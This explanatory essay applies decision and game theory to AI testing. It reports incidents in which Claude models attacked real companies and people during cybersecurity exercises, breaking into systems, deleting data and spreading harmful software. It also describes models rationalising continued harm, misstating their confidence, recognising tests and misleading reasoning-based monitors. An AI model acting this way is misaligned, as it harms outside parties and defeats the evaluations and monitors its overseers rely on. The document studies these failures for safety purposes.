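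A milder failure of reasoning is to ignore what a question reveals, as the warehouse operator does. Garber and colleagues show that giving such a person more information can lower the expected payoff, so an assistant may do better by telling them less. Their examples in which better information reduces waiting don't require the person to infer anything from a question. In the File Deletion Game, a user who draws no conclusion from being asked still makes the right choices.

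The last assumption is that both sides know the rules of the game. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate beliefs even when the assistant filters what they see. An accurate probability distribution over possible policies is also enough. Users of a language model agent have neither the policy nor such a distribution, since nobody writes the policy down. People and assistants may settle on shared conventions through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods for both to learn a nearly optimal joint policy over repeated rounds. In these methods, the person changes habits rarely while the assistant adapts quickly, so learning would be harder if the assistant's conventions changed with every update.

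Emmons and colleagues suggest that an assistant could show when it has filtered something and let the user undo it. For the list of software versions, a line reading "4 incompatible versions hidden", with a button to show them, would be enough. The user would know the rule without inferring it, and could catch the assistant's mistake if one of the four actually works.

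## Modelling an agent that cannot tell a test from the real world

An agent in a security exercise finds a database that may be part of the exercise or belong to a real company. Breaking into it gains 1 point if the database is simulated and loses 1,000 if it is real. If p is the probability that the database is simulated, the expected value of breaking in is p − 1,000(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. At p = 0.99, the expected value is about −9.

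Whether the setting is real is a hidden state, and the agent can update its belief with Bayes' rule. Suppose the prompt describes a simulation, and such descriptions are right 95% of the time. The agent then gets a tool output that is 20 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. The odds of a simulation fall from 19:1 to 19:20, so the agent's belief that it is in a simulation falls from 0.95 to 0.49. Even a belief of 0.95 was far too low to justify breaking into a system.

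An agent can always explain such evidence away by supposing that the simulation is a perfect copy of the internet. No observation counts against this idea, because a perfect copy would produce everything the real internet does, but the idea starts with a low probability. If one simulation in 1,000 is that good, the agent should assign an initial probability of 0.00095 to a perfect copy and 0.05 to reality. Once it sees something no ordinary simulation could produce, only those two possibilities remain, and the probability of a simulation is about 0.02.

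### Tests the agent can't recognize

Developers test agents in simulated settings before releasing them, and an agent that recognizes the test can behave well only while it lasts. Tewolde and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which some diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests. They model testing as a problem of imperfect recall. The developer deploys the agent only if it behaves well in every test. Tests and real use belong to one information set, so the agent doesn't know whether a session is real or whether it has already passed a test.

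The absentminded driver's payoffs fit this case. The agent gets 0 for misbehaving in any test, 4 for misbehaving only once deployed, and 1 for behaving well throughout. If it behaves well with probability p each time and there are n tests, its expected payoff is

pⁿ(4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 4n/(3n + 3), or at p = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With one test, the best p is 2/3, the same as the driver's.

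| Agent | Behaves well each time | Passes every test | Gets deployed and misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't recognize tests, one test | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Can't recognize tests, two tests | 8/9 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Can't recognize tests, three tests | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognizes every test | Only in tests | 1 | 1 |

The tests *screen* agents, because one that misbehaves 10% of the time has only a 12% chance of passing 20 tests, while one that prefers to behave well passes them all. They also *discipline* an agent that would rather misbehave, because any attempt might happen in a test and end its chance of deployment.

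The number of tests needed depends on the agent's reward for misbehaving after deployment. If that reward is B instead of 4, the agent's best plan is to behave well every time only if there are at least B − 1 tests. A reward of 1,000 therefore requires at least 999 tests.

Tests can also fail to fully deter an agent that recognizes only some of them. Suppose each test contains a sign that the agent notices with probability q, and real use never contains it. The agent behaves well when it sees the sign. With one test, once q reaches 4/7 (about 57%), its best plan is to misbehave whenever it sees no sign. With three tests and q = 0.5, it misbehaves a quarter of the time when it sees no sign, although three tests it could not recognize would have deterred it completely.

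Tewolde and colleagues extend the model to several kinds of test, such as testing a language model on essays, code and emotional support. An agent may then behave well in one kind so that it can misbehave in another once deployed. A good record on essays may therefore partly reflect what the agent expects to gain from writing code.

### Paying to simulate an agent

Testing takes time and money, so people will sometimes skip it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who could let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000. If Alice can't check what the AI will do, she should leave her money in the bank.

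Now suppose Alice can spend $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. In one equilibrium, the company has the AI defect 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and trusts it blindly otherwise. Simulating saves her $100,000 in 7% of cases, which averages to the $7,000 it costs. The company makes $25,000 if the AI cooperates, and the same on average if it defects, since it then has a one-in-six chance of making $150,000. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000.

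If simulating cost only $1,000, the AI would defect 1% of the time, but Alice would simulate it as often as before. Her rate of checking depends on the company's incentive to defect, which hasn't changed. The game also still has an equilibrium in which the company usually defects and Alice keeps her money in the bank. In some other games, simulation makes both sides worse off, for example when the simulated player will cooperate only if it can keep something private.

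Alice's check reveals exactly what the AI will do, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a test may reveal only how often a model would defect. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can remove the benefit of simulating the AI. In its example, a cooperative AI earns each side $20,000, a defecting one loses Alice her $100,000, and simulating costs $2,000. The AI's owner can lower its rate of cooperation to 83.3%, at which Alice only breaks even on average if she trusts it. She can't earn back the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate, and no deal is made.

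The benefit returns if Alice can also trust the AI partially, with less to gain and less to lose. An AI that cooperates less than about 88% of the time would then get only partial trust, so its owner has a reason to keep it from falling below that level. At 88%, full trust earns Alice about $5,900 on average, which more than covers the cost of the simulation. A developer could offer partial trust by giving an agent limited permissions, provided the agent can't tell how far they extend.

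Agents can also simulate each other. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Letting them watch one simulation of their own encounter doesn't lead them to cooperate, because an agent that has watched a simulation knows that it is the real agent and defects.

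Suppose instead that the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the chain stops. Every agent then has only a 1% chance of being real. If every agent defects after seeing any defection at a lower level, an agent that defects gains with probability 0.01 and spoils cooperation at the levels above with probability 0.99, so it does better by cooperating. This game is provably equivalent to one the agents repeat indefinitely, where cooperation is also possible. As in repeated games, the threat of defection can also support unfair deals, such as one agent accepting exploitation whenever the number of levels below it is divisible by ten.

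### Real systems taken for simulated ones

The Claude models in the incidents mentioned earlier made the opposite mistake by treating the real internet as part of an exercise. They were wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's machines, and the prompts set no limits on where it could search.

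Four models entered real systems in seven runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours each. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 copied and deleted user data at a real company whose name was nearly the same as that of the fictional company in its test. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into unrelated systems.

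Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, before it found the Opus 4.6 case. The report described the models' mistaken belief as arguably reasonable and the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic also took some comfort from the internal research model, the newest of the three, which stopped when it recognized a real company.

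By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their written reasoning alone. The two faults named in its new assessment are *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and *recklessness*, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. In the decision at the start of this section, an agent with biased reasoning would have a distorted p, and a reckless agent would ignore the loss of 1,000.

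Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning when it took the year 2026 on the systems as proof that the setting was staged. People use a model after its training data ends, so the model should expect real systems to show dates later than its training data.

### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize signs that a system was real, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in three cases, or 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address whether the evidence was real.

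The gap was smaller in the internal research model's reasoning. The model spent about 50,000 tokens checking whether the internet was real. It classed 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, compared with 66% for fresh copies, and concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet. When Anthropic reran this stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

Some gap is reasonable, because the fresh copies lacked the prompt that described a simulation. If the agent starts with a 0.95 probability that it is in a simulation, one output that is four times likelier in reality lowers that probability only to 0.83. Three such outputs, if independent, lower it to 0.23. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The prompt could justify doubting the first few signs that the environment was real, but not hundreds of them.

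### Editing the evidence and rerunning

A second method tests whether the model's belief that the setting is simulated causes its behavior. Researchers cut the record at a chosen point, edit what the model has seen and let it continue from there several times. In longer reruns, another model simulates the tool outputs. If this belief caused Mythos 5's actions, evidence that the setting was real should have made it stop.

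Anthropic did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the target was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that possibility in its reasoning, from about 11% of reruns to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from following the original plan, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

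Mythos 5's answers to questions also didn't match its actions. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% and defended carrying on. With a loss of 1,000 points at stake, even 1% is ten times too high to justify continuing. When the model admitted some chance of harm and had to explain why it was continuing, it switched to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

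Momentum seems to explain part of this. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the prompt ended with a message limiting the exercise to the named systems, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed that message.

The reruns also made the July account less reassuring. When the internal research model was restarted from the point where it had stopped its attack, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped later in others if each further action gave it another chance to stop, but the experiment can't establish that.

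The hidden fact that mattered for Opus 4.7 was whether it had permission. In its reasoning, it described the company as real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Evidence that the business was long established barely changed how often Opus 4.7 acted against it (67%, compared with 69% without the evidence). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, mostly cases where it only read data, and a direct message from the operator cut the rate to zero. A model of this agent therefore needs two hidden variables: whether the target is real and whether the agent is allowed to act on it.

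The available actions also affected what the models did. The early Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable and repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but the command for abandoning it didn't work. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a penalty-free way to end the task, the model used it in every rerun that started soon after its target went offline, and in 40% of those that started after its long check of whether the internet was real.

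### Replications and their limits

Anthropic then built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

These rates don't estimate how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior and nobody knows how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. In every harmful run, the model also treated at least part of the setting as fake in its reasoning, this time correctly. The reruns of the original incidents have a different weakness, because they begin partway through a harmful course of action that the model may just continue. Language models also graded most of the results.

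Training may have encouraged the belief that the environment is simulated. Many training environments are, so a model that assumes this will usually be right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 reasoned that reckless or dishonest acts were excusable because the website or program was a mock-up. However, the rate fell during training, and Anthropic found no single cause.

An agent's false belief that it is in a simulation can also mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

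The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. A prompt that wrongly ruled out internet access therefore can't fully explain such behavior.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the worst of these runs by editing the summary that Mythos 5 received after a compaction. The edits added facts indicating that the model's target, a software developer, was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four added facts, the model acknowledged in most of its answers to direct questions that an attack would harm a real person. With 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT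 ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 also drew conclusions that its evidence couldn't support. For example, it inferred that the developer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they acknowledged real harm in their own answers, so the problem is not unique to Mythos 5 or to Anthropic.

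### When the model suspects a test

Current models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, adds that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

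A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave well, but a model may behave worse if it thinks its victims are imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from Claude Opus 5.5 in their edited reruns, but they think its awareness of possible alignment tests may partly explain this. They left GPT-6 Astra out of that experiment because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to be informative. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognized the test.

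Clean test results can be much weaker evidence of safety if a model can recognize tests. Suppose an evaluator assigns a probability of 0.8 that a model is safe and 0.2 that it misbehaves in a fifth of the sessions it takes to be real. If the model can't recognize tests, 50 clean results make the evaluator almost certain that it is safe. If an unsafe model recognizes 96% of tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 0.8% of tests and has a 67% chance of passing all 50. In that case, 50 clean results raise the evaluator's probability that the model is safe only from 0.80 to 0.86.

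AISI's 96% may not be a rate of recognition in this sense. A model whose reasoning mentions a possible test may still consider it unlikely, and a model that is just as suspicious in real use can't use its suspicion to tell tests from real use. To find out whether a model can, an evaluator would also need to measure its suspicion in real sessions.

### Acting as if the setting were real

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Some models describe their setting as simulated even during real use, so an evaluator who discounts such cases may dismiss a fault that will reappear there. Similarly, an agent that is unsure whether its setting is real should act as if it is.

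This advice makes sense for harmful acts because, in the opening example, an agent gives up only 1 point by holding back in a simulation but loses 1,000 by acting in reality. An agent that follows the advice also behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which makes its test results more informative. But the advice can't replace tests that the agent doesn't recognize, because an agent that wants the 4 points for misbehaving once deployed has no reason to follow it.

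The advice also has drawbacks. Developers run security exercises to learn what a model can do, and a model that refuses to attack a simulated machine will seem less capable than it is. Such caution is also excessive for minor acts. If a mistake in reality loses 3 points instead of 1,000, the agent need only be 75% sure that it is in a simulation to act, and an agent that treats every practice file as real will waste time asking for permission.

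Anthropic weighed a similar trade-off while training Mythos 5. Some early training tasks rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, but Anthropic saw weak signs that they made it lazy. It trained one version of the model with these tasks and another without them, and the second version also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave the tasks out, and no longer thinks they did much to make the model lazy. In a later experiment, training with more such tasks lowered the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10.

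Operators can avoid much of the trade-off by listing the systems the agent may attack. The agent can then use its full abilities on those and leave everything else alone, whether or not the setting is real. A list also covers the case of Opus 4.7, which attacked the company even after identifying it as real. A reminder of the limits lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns, so the scaffold should also block connections to unlisted systems.
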